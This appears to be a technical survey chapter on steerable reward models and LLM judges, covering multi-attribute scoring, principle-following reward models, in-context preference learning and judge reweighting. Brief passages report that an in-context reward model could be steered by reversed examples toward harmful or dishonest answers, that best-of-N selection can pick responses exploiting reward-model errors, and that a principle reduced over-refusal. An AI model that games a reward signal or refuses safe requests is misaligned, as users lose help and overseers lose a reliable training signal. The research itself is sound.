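ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, GPT-4 Turbo as a prompted judge scored 84.2, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 89.3. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the separate attributes, since ArmoRM also had the gating network and much more data.

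### Substituting a user's weights

A user can replace the gating network's weights, g₁ to g₁₉, with their own without retraining. A system could also skip the sum and compare the 19 outputs with a target profile.

Replacing the gating network's weights with the user's own loses the network's adjustment to each question. A compromise is to multiply the network's weights by the user's priorities and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives helpfulness 0.6, honesty 0.2 and safety 0.2, and a user wants honesty to count three times as much as usual. The new weights are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. Safety would still get more weight if the question were dangerous.

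Someone who wants short answers needs the uncorrected verbosity score, because applying the correction to verbosity itself would subtract the whole score and leave nothing to weight.

The attributes and their meanings stay fixed. Ruth can raise honesty, but the honesty output imitates GPT-4's ratings, which may not match her idea of honesty. Nadia has a bigger problem, because none of the 19 outputs measures care or respect for authority. As Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) note in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, a reward model of this kind can't adapt after training, although some newer designs accept new criteria.

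### What the builder must supply

A builder who wants a care score has to define care, write a rating scale with examples, and have people or a language model rate many responses on it. Several people should rate each response, because their agreement shows whether the definition is clear enough to learn from.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Their raw agreement was 0.49 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and removed pairs on which those three were still far apart, which raised agreement to 0.84. Removing pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.88 and left about 7,100 pairs. The higher figures describe the cleaned data, so they don't show that people agree this well about ordinary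 responses.

Steering relies on ratings that users can share, so disagreement about attributes is a particular problem for it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2. Helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart on the five-point scale for 43% of responses, and correctness ratings were that far apart for 42%. A model trained on the average rating would give a middling correctness score to a response that half its raters thought was right and half thought was wrong.

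Ratings on several attributes are also scarcer than simple comparisons. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compensated by training two output layers on one language model, one on comparisons and the other on attribute ratings, so that both kinds of data shape the hidden state the layers share. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses, averaging the attribute scores identified the better answer on RewardBench 79.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% after training on the ratings alone. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gating network matched ArmoRM's 90.4% on the benchmark's four main categories, although ArmoRM used almost 30 times as many rated examples.

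This method may make the model less useful for steering, because comparisons teach it which answer people prefer overall, and that could pull its attribute scores towards general quality. RewardBench wouldn't show this, because it tests only whether the model picks the better answer.

Each attribute needs its own test on responses the model didn't see in training. Huo and colleagues tested six attributes by training a simple classifier on the hidden states of existing reward models. QRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, beat an ordinary Llama model of the same size by 6.1 percentage points on harmlessness but by only 0.9 on correctness, where it scored 70.3%.

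High accuracy can also be misleading. Five of the reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave every response the most common label. A builder should compare each result with the accuracy of always choosing that label.

If the language model is frozen, the builder can add an attribute later by fitting one more output to new ratings, without changing the other outputs. The builder still has to train any gating network to weight the new output. If the builder also retrains the language model, every output can change and needs testing again.

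A frozen model may not represent the new attribute in a form that a linear layer can use. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, keeps its language model frozen but gives each attribute a small Transformer network instead of a linear layer. Each network takes the hidden states of the last 50 tokens as input. This worked better than a simpler output layer, and the networks take only 300 MB of graphics memory.

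### Selecting answers and training on scores

Best-of-N selection is practical even with many candidates because the reward model produces a numerical score quickly and scores each response only once. A larger N gives more choice but also raises the chance of selecting a response that scores well because of the reward model's errors (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

The score can also serve as the training signal in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for this, tries to maximise:

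average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL divergence measures how much the new model's responses differ from the original's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. The developers must choose the attribute weights before training because the reward has to be a single number. A model trained on Nadia's mix would still follow that mix when answering Ruth, so Ruth would need another round of training or a model that takes her weights as an input.

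### Why good selection may not mean good training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in both uses. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The 1,865 questions cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic, and some have several correct answers.

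Malik and colleagues took 16 responses per question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. The questions came from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2, including tests of maths, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 improved its average by similar amounts, to about the 60.3 reached by a version trained directly on comparisons.

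Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse. The largest drop came when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, as when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train Tulu. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different kinds of questions than those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a good one, instead of downloading the model with the highest score.

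This is partly because selection uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Selection picks the same answer with either model, but the second provides a very weak signal for training the language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to most of what the language model writes. The spread of scores also depends on the language model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

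Errors also have different effects in the two uses. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified model of training in which the push towards an answer is:

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a language model writes a mediocre answer half the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and a poor one otherwise, and the correct rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.31. Training pushes the model towards each answer by the answer's probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. That push is 0.145 for the mediocre answer and only 0.007 for the excellent one, so training can stall on mediocre answers for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, the push towards that answer becomes slightly negative, and the push towards the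 excellent one rises to 0.010.

The same error would harm selection, because most sets of candidates would contain no excellent answer and the reward model could no longer tell a mediocre answer from a poor one. Shang and colleagues developed accuracy measures that account for how much each error harms training. These usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

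A reward model's benchmark accuracy doesn't always predict how well it selects responses. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, retraining on a language model's own outputs improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy. Builders should test a reward model on candidate responses from the system that will use it.

### How current multi-attribute models perform

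Wang, He and colleagues compared reward models on five benchmarks in September 2026. Their model, DRM-Multi, uses the same 19 attributes and frozen base model (FsfairX) as ArmoRM. It draws 32 samples from a range of plausible scores instead of predicting one score per attribute, so it can represent divided opinion. The table gives average results.

| Scorer | Type | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Reward model, 19 attributes | 62.3 |
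| FsfairX | Reward model, one score | 64.3 |
| DRM-Multi | Reward model, 19 attributes | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Reward model, one score | 76.9 |

ArmoRM scored well above its Bradley–Terry rival on the original RewardBench, but it now scores below the model it was built on. It also produced the smallest gain when Wang, He and colleagues used each reward model to train Tulu. Tulu's score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench rose from 59.4 to 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX and 74.8 with DRM-Multi.

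The best single-score model leads DRM-Multi by more than 10 points. The prompted judges in the table date from 2024, and newer ones do better. On RewardBench 2, where DRM-Multi scores 65.6 and ArmoRM 66.5, Malik and colleagues measured 79.5 for the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These benchmarks test how well a scorer predicts general preference. DRM-Multi's results, for instance, use the plain average of its attribute scores, so they don't show how often it would select the answer closest to Nadia's or Ruth's profile.

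Some evidence suggests that these models' scores reflect moral differences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models pairs of actions, one that followed a social norm and one that broke it, without stating the norm. ArmoRM gave the action that followed the norm a higher overall score in 90% of pairs. Its hidden state therefore probably contains information that a builder with suitable ratings could use to train a new output for care or authority.

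## Reward models that can be redirected without retraining

ArmoRM's attributes are fixed, but some newer reward models take the standard of judgement as an input. One kind receives a written principle along with the question, much as a prompted judge does. Another receives pairs of answers to other questions, with the user's preferred answer marked in each. Developers train both kinds only once, before they know which standards users will want.

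### Scoring against a written principle

Ordinary preference data records which answers people chose but not why. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that a reward model therefore has to infer the reason and may learn an irrelevant one, such as length. Their model is given the reason as a written principle. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. One principle favours clear, concise language without jargon.

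Language models produced all the training data. Several models answered each question while trying to follow a principle. Four others (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored every answer from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the principle, and ranked the answers. An algorithm then kept the longest ranking in which at least a set number of the four, such as three, agreed on the order of every pair. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

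RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. RewardAnything writes out its reasoning, then a score for each answer and a ranking. Yu and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several evaluations of the same case and training makes the better ones more likely. Agreement with the consensus counts for 85% of an evaluation's reward and correct format for 15%. Large errors lower the reward more than small ones. For example, if the consensus scores of three answers are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward more than swapping the last two.

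To build the test, RABench, Yu and colleagues applied the 50 unused principles to questions from RewardBench. Two people checked each consensus ranking, and RABench consists of the 1,002 rankings that both accepted, which contain 31,806 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each scorer ordered correctly.

| Scorer | Type | RABench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | Principle-following reward model | 81.9 |
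| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted judge | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 72.8 |
| FsfairX | Reward model, one score | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 71.3 |
| GRM | Reward model, one score | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward | Reward model, one score | 63.0 |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 10.6 points, almost to GPT-4.1's. However, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four models that helped set the correct answers, and RewardAnything learned from the same four. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with those models. The human check reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the two people accepted or rejected finished rankings instead of making their own.

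The training method mattered as much as the data. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate the consensus evaluations directly, accuracy fell to 62.3%, below that of the untrained model. When the model scored without written reasoning, accuracy was 73.9%.

A principle can also correct a known bias, such as a preference for long, well-formatted answers. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. Yu and colleagues gave every scorer a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length. RewardAnything scored 83.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 77.0%, with the benchmark's four domains weighted equally. Principles worked best when they contained ranked goals and structured rules.

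To score answers for Nadia, a system could run RewardAnything once for each attribute, with a principle such as "give higher scores to answers that spare people pain", and rescale the scores from 1–5 to 0–1. The distance rule could then compare them with her profile. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, and RABench measures only how well answers are ranked under one principle at a time, not their absolute scores.

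A single principle can instead state the whole mix in words. In a case study, Yu and colleagues wrote one saying that the model should refuse harmful requests, rarely refuse safe ones, and offer alternatives when it refuses, in a gentle tone. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 questions with no preference labels, using RewardAnything's scores under this principle. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests and more often offered an alternative when it refused a harmful one. A ranked list of goals like this would suit Ruth, who puts honesty first, better than someone who wants moderate amounts of several qualities.

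Later work extends the idea beyond single answers. The judge in *AdaPRA* (2026) takes rubrics as input, applies them to the long series of actions that AI agents take in data science, and can revise the rubrics.

### Yes-or-no principles from human feedback

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, takes its principles from people's comments. The feedback is binary because an answer either fulfils a principle or doesn't. The researchers, at NVIDIA, argue that people can agree more easily on whether an answer is concise than on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for concision.

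The researchers started from HelpSteer3-Feedback, in which more than 7,000 annotators had written comments on pairs of answers to 40,821 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 extracted principles and verdicts from each comment, such as "clarity: yes", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers discarded principles with no matching quotation, along with the 13.8% that the model marked as partly fulfilled. They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging those that meant the same thing left 33,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings. In a check of 126 cases, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and verdict 88.9% of the time.

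The main model, Flexible Principles, is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Given a question, an answer and a principle, it predicts a single word, Yes or No. The reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

reward = ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)

If Yes has a probability of 0.9 and No has 0.1, the reward is 2.2. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is 0.4. The researchers trained a second version, based on Qwen3-32B, that reasons in writing before it gives the verdict.

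They tested both on PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of answers to questions about general topics, science, code and other languages. Each pair concerns one of seven qualities: clarity, accuracy, relevance, lack of repetition, use of the right language, inclusion of essential information, and coverage of everything the prompt asked for. For each pair, all three human annotators agreed that one answer had the quality and the other lacked it. RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the other two tests in the table, mostly concern correctness.

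| Reward model | PrincipleBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Principles | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Bradley–Terry model, similar data | 89.5 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Flexible Principles with reasoning | 83.8 | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| RewardAnything | 73.5 | 83.1 | 62.6 |

The Bradley–Terry model never receives the principle, yet it is only 2.1 points behind on PrincipleBench, a gap of about ten pairs out of 487. Nearly everyone wants all seven qualities, so the answer that is better overall is usually the right choice. This makes PrincipleBench a weak test of redirection. RABench is a stronger test, since ordinary reward models scored only 63% to 71% on it. Neither benchmark includes requests for less of something that people usually value, such as Ruth's request for less deference.

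Written reasoning improved results on correctness but worsened them on PrincipleBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about maths and code focus on correctness even when the principle concerns repetition or clarity. A builder who wants scores for care or authority should test versions with and without written reasoning.

RewardAnything also scores low because it evaluates the answers together, and the researchers counted a choice as correct only if it was right in both orders. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. Flexible Principles scores each answer alone, so order can't affect its scores.

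The score also depends on the choice of principle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues picked a suitable one for each part of JudgeBench. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, which removed most of the lead over the Bradley–Terry model. The comparison did not include a general model prompted with the same principles, so it doesn't show whether the training works better than a good prompt.

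The yes-or-no format has a drawback for a target profile because the probability of Yes measures how likely an answer is to fulfil the principle, not how fully it does so. A moderately kind answer could get 0.95 because it is clearly kind, and a very kind one could get 0.97. The researchers removed partly fulfilled principles from the training data, so the model had few chances to learn intermediate levels. Its scores may suit a weighted sum or a minimum level of honesty better than a target of 0.6.

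### Learning a standard from example choices

Some people find it easier to choose between answers than to write a principle. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues proposed a reward model that learns from such choices. Its input consists of several example questions, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, followed by the new question and one answer to score. It contains no instructions. The examples replace the profile, so Ruth would give the system a set of her past choices instead of stating a level of honesty.

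The method is called variational in-context reward modelling. For each answer, the model returns a utility u, which works like an ordinary reward, and a confidence score s. For two answers, y⁺ and y⁻, these give an estimated probability μ that the user prefers y⁺, and a concentration τ that says how firm the estimate is:

μ = σ(u⁺ − u⁻)

τ = softplus(s⁺) + softplus(s⁻) + 1

The formula for μ is the Bradley–Terry formula, and softplus(s) = ln(1 + eˢ) turns any number into a positive one. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each preference probability from 0 to 1 is:

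z ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

Here z is the unknown probability that the user prefers y⁺. Its mean is μ, and a larger τ makes its distribution narrower. If μ is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.19 when τ is 4 and 0.07 when τ is 40.

Training starts from a prior, which represents what the model should assume before it has any evidence. Hong and colleagues use Beta(1, 1), a flat line on which every probability is equally plausible. For a training pair in which y⁺ was the preferred answer, the loss is:

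loss = −E[ln z] + λ(N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

The first term falls as the model puts more probability on the preferred answer. The second penalises the model for moving away from the flat prior. The penalty's strength is λ(N) = λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the input. It shrinks as N grows, so the model can be more confident when it has more evidence about the user.

The best values of μ and τ follow from combining the two terms. Let q(z) be the density of the model's Beta distribution. The flat prior has a density of 1 everywhere, so the KL term is just E[ln q(z)], and the loss becomes:

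loss = λ(N) × E[ln(q(z) / z^(1/λ(N)))]

This is smallest when q(z) has the same shape as z^(1/λ(N)), which is the shape of Beta(1 + 1/λ(N), 1). The mean of that distribution is:

μ* = (1 + 1/λ(N)) / (2 + 1/λ(N))

If λ is 1, the penalty is 1/N and the formula simplifies to μ* = (N + 1)/(N + 2), with τ* = N + 2. The best preference probability is then 2/3 with one example and 17/18, or about 0.94, with sixteen. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training has no such optimum, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows.

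These values are the training targets for pairs with a known outcome, and the model can give any probability for a new pair. The restraint was also weaker in practice, because Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 in their main tests, which raises the two values to 11/12 and 161/162.

The penalty nonetheless made a large difference. In one test, Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the example choices and measured the gap between that share and the model's own choices. With 32 examples, the average gap was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained to read examples and 0.25 for the new method without the penalty. The new method's gap was 0.14 with a fixed penalty and 0.10 with one that shrank as N grew.

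### How far examples change the scores

On RM-Bench, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, all from the same domain as the test questions, such as chat or maths. The final score is only slightly above the 70.2% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and the 70.3% of Qwen3-4B as a prompted judge, neither of which had examples. With only a handful of examples, the new model was worse than both. Its advantage is that it can be redirected with examples. When Hong and colleagues gave the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the 64 examples, its accuracy fell to 67.8%.

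Reversing all the choices in the examples tests this more directly. On two benchmarks of safety and helpfulness, the model followed the reversed preferences more closely as the number of examples grew, even when those preferences favoured harmful or dishonest answers. Its accuracy reached up to 89%. Hong and colleagues warn that such a model needs safeguards that apply whatever the examples favour.

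They also tested partial reversals on moral dilemmas from a game called *princi/pal*, using examples from a separate safety dataset. If 30% of the examples were reversed, for instance, a perfectly calibrated model would follow the reversed preference on 30% of the dilemmas. The average gap between these two shares was 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64. It was smaller than the gap for Qwen3-4B as a generative judge at every number of examples tested.

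This kind of calibration resembles distributional pluralism, because the model follows each preference in proportion to its share of the examples. A user who wants each answer to be both honest and kind needs the model to recognise a good compromise, which the dilemma test doesn't measure.

Another test mixed two kinds of examples in five ratios. Some showed that a harmless question deserves an answer, and others that a dangerous one deserves a refusal. As the share of the first kind rose, the model became steadily better at preferring answers to harmless questions and worse at preferring refusals of dangerous ones, so the ratio could be used to adjust the balance. With Qwen3-4B as the base, some ratios gave high accuracy on both, which is possible because the two goals apply to different questions. Care and honesty, however, can conflict within a single answer, as in the advice to Nadia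 and Ruth.

Other reward models that read examples have responded much less to the choices in them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained such models from small Qwen and Llama models, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples. The swapped labels describe a user with opposite preferences, yet only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed. The examples did have an effect. On one dataset, they raised the Qwen model's accuracy in training from 48% to 97%, but it scored only 53% on new pairs. The researchers suspect that the models used shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked before.

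They did not test Hong and colleagues' model, which has a larger base and a different loss. That model's reversal results suggest it does use the labels, at least when the examples share a clear theme such as safety. Anyone building this kind of reward model can run the same check by swapping a user's choices and counting how many selections change.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to store the choices in a small part of the model's weights. For each example, the model makes one update:

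new W = W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

W is a table of weights inside the model, k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the size of the step. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the same examples push the scores the opposite way. The update takes one pass through the model and no conventional retraining. With this method, 78% of predictions changed after a swap, and the Qwen model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 53% to 75%.

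### Mixes of several attributes

None of these tests covers a mix as detailed as a profile of six moral foundations. Hong and colleagues mixed two goals and left larger sets of conflicting goals to future work. An earlier model, from *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024), comes closer. It was tested on simulated users whose choices followed a weighted sum of helpfulness and honesty, or of those two and truthfulness. Accuracy improved across the whole range of weights as the model saw more of a user's choices, up to ten. The ratings behind the choices came from the UltraFeedback dataset, so the simulated users were more consistent than people are.

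Examples are informative only when the attributes pull in different directions. Suppose a user cares either about attribute 1 alone or about attribute 2 alone, with equal chances, and always picks the answer that scores higher on it. Kobalczyk and colleagues proved that, if the scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, the best possible guess after one example is wrong with probability:

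error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

If the correlation ρ between two attributes is −1, every pair requires a choice between them, so one example is enough to show which one Ruth prefers. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity is 0.06, which would give an error of 26%. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, which would give an error of 44%, barely better than chance. A system that collects examples from Ruth should therefore show her pairs in which the more honest answer is the less kind one.

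Users with more complicated mixes are harder to predict. PersonalLLM, one of Wang, Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks, simulates each user by combining the scores of several reward models in different proportions. Models given examples in the input scored 51% and 56% on it, and the weight updates raised these scores to only 61% and 63%.

Binary choices may also hide how much a user values a second attribute. Suppose two answers always differ by one unit on both honesty and care, and each difference is equally likely to go either way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user with weights of 0.4 on honesty and 0.1 on care picks the more honest answer 60% of the time and the more caring one 52% of the time. A user with weights of 4 and 1 picks the more honest answer 97% of the time but the more caring one still only 52% of the time. The second user's care weight is ten times the first's, but it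 rarely affects the choice because the honesty weight is so large.

A model that converts such averages into weights by a fixed linear rule would give both users nearly the same care weight. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) proved in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple one-layer network of this kind can stay wrong about some new users however many choices it sees. Deeper networks aren't confined to a linear rule, so the proof doesn't settle what a full language model can do. The researchers address the error by also recording how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

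## Accuracy with few labels and with many

A developer with preference labels can use them to fine-tune the judge, which may change how it processes answers as well as how it ranks them, or can leave the judge unchanged and use the labels only to set the attribute weights. Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches in September 2026. Fitting weights worked better with a few hundred labels per dataset, but fine-tuning usually worked better with about two thousand.

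### Perceiving attributes and prioritising them

Cao and colleagues divide a judge's verdict into two steps, perception and prioritisation. In the first, the judge compares two responses on one attribute, such as clarity, and reports which has more of it. In the second, the judge weighs the attributes to make an overall choice. Two judges can therefore disagree because they perceive the responses differently or because they weigh the attributes differently.

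To separate these causes, the researchers used 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Twenty-one language models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, picked the better response in each pair. The models also compared the responses on 87 attributes, with one attribute per call and each pair shown in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. A comparison counted only if the model chose the same response in both orders.

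Judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges that chose the same winner. (Both figures leave out the two smallest models, which picked the second response about 80% of the time.) In one example, a user asks for the best home workout routine; response A recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, and response B lists exercises. The judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found A more insightful.

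Agreement was much lower on some attributes that often decide which response is better. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness and 50% expected by chance. Changing how much each attribute counts can't resolve disagreements about the facts.

The 85.9% also covers only the clearest comparisons. When the winners differed, both judges gave a consistent answer on 22% of the possible comparisons. If every first answer is counted, agreement falls to 69.5%. The 87 attributes don't include care or respect for authority. Empathy is probably the closest to care. Judges with different winners agreed on empathy 89.6% of the time, but both gave a consistent answer in only about 5% of cases.

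The researchers then estimated each judge's priorities with the logistic formula for learning weights from past choices. An attribute counts as 1 if the judge finds more of it in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. Suppose a judge has a weight of 1.2 on insight, 0.5 on specificity and 0 on everything else, with no general leaning towards A. For the workout question, it finds more insight in A and more specificity in B, so the sum is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which gives A a 67% chance of being chosen. A judge that finds the same differences but has the two weights reversed gives A a 33% chance.

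The fitted weights predicted about 82% of a judge's own choices. When each judge's data was split in half, the weights from the two halves agreed with a reliability of at least 0.91. The average correlation between different judges' weights was lower, at 0.61, and it was 0.58 when the researchers fitted every judge's choices to one shared set of attribute comparisons. Differences in how judges perceived the attributes therefore can't account for all the variation in the weights.

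### Fitting new weights to outside labels

Cao and colleagues also fitted the same formula to each dataset's reference labels instead of the judge's own choices. These labels came from people, AI models or benchmark answers. They fitted 87 new weights per dataset on three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest, without changing the judge or its attribute comparisons. Mean agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

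Part of this gain comes from RM-Bench, an unusually easy dataset. In the pairs that the researchers took from it, the correct response is always plain and the incorrect one is longer and more heavily formatted. Weights that penalise length and formatting can rank nearly all of these pairs correctly, and agreement on them rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. Without RM-Bench, the mean gain was 3.99 points.

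Results varied across the other datasets. Agreement rose by 16.5 points on human judgments from MT-Bench but by only 0.11 points on HelpSteer2. On JudgeBench, where the correct answer matters most, it fell by 2.35 points. Kimi-K3, the most accurate judge before reweighting, dropped there from 93.5% to 80.5%. A capable judge can often work out which answer is right, and summing attribute comparisons probably discards some of that reasoning, so reweighting suits differences of taste better than questions with a correct answer.

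For steering, reweighting has the same limitation as rankings: its comparisons suit a weighted sum but not a target level such as 0.6.

### How many labels each method needs

Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the judges with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each judge matched the reference label. "All" means a median of 2,131 labels per dataset and 35,156 in total.

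| Method | Labels per dataset | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge | 0 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 32 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| Reweighting | 128 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
| Reweighting | 256 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 256 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting | All | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
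| Fine-tuning | All | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |

With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges, by 1.5 to 5.4 points, and fine-tuning made two of the judges less accurate. With all the labels, fine-tuning beat reweighting on the three Qwen judges, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Each fine-tuning condition had only one run, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

A likely reason is that a label shows which response won but not why. If the label for the workout question favours A, fine-tuning could teach the judge that insight matters more than specificity, that A is the more specific response after all, or that cautious answers are better. A few hundred labels leave most of these explanations possible. Reweighting has less to learn because it keeps the attribute comparisons fixed and fits only the weights.

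That restriction becomes a disadvantage when there are more labels. One set of weights per dataset can't favour correctness in a maths question and warmth in a letter of condolence, or repair a mistaken comparison, but fine-tuning can do both. Cao and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

With only 32 or 64 labels per dataset, reweighting made Qwen3.5-27B slightly less accurate. In a separate test of nine judges on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. Ruth is unlikely to make that many choices, so a system would do better to ask her for the weights.

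A small set of labelled examples can also go in the prompt. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared this with fitting a small statistical model to the judge's outputs, and the prompt examples did poorly by comparison. In tests by Adams and colleagues, they added less than two points.

For each judge, using only the 12 attributes with the largest weights came within half a point of using all 87. But the researchers used all the training labels to identify those 12, so a developer with few labels would have to choose attributes another way.

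### Why a rubric doesn't set the weights

Listing the important attributes in a rubric may seem to do the same job as reweighting. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show why it doesn't, using the question of how to get to a campus. Response A mentions walking and the bus and notes that walking is free. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria:

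- names two travel options;
- mentions the cost;
- selects one option;
- uses at most 12 words.

Response A meets the first two of the rubric's four criteria, and response B meets the last two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the last two have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric is consistent with both sets of weights, so a judge that picks a winner is assuming weights the rubric doesn't specify.

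For each judge and dataset, Cao and colleagues wrote the six attributes with the largest fitted weights into a rubric. They also refitted weights for the same six. The rubric improved all four judges, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Reweighting did better than the rubric on three judges, by 1.8 to 2.8 points, and was 0.07 points behind it on Qwen3.5-27B.

The rubric also had unpredictable effects on how the judges weighted the attributes. It made Qwen3.5-4B more accurate but moved the weights implied by its choices further from the target. The rubric may have changed how the model compared the responses on each attribute, but the researchers didn't measure the attributes again to check.

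Pan, Xia and colleagues examined what judges do when criteria conflict. They told six open-weight models which response was ahead on each of five criteria, so the models had nothing to score. They also told the models to withhold a verdict if each response was ahead on at least one criterion, and not to count which was ahead on more. All six models got every clear case right, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases a model picked the same response after the two swapped places, and that response was always the one ahead on more criteria.

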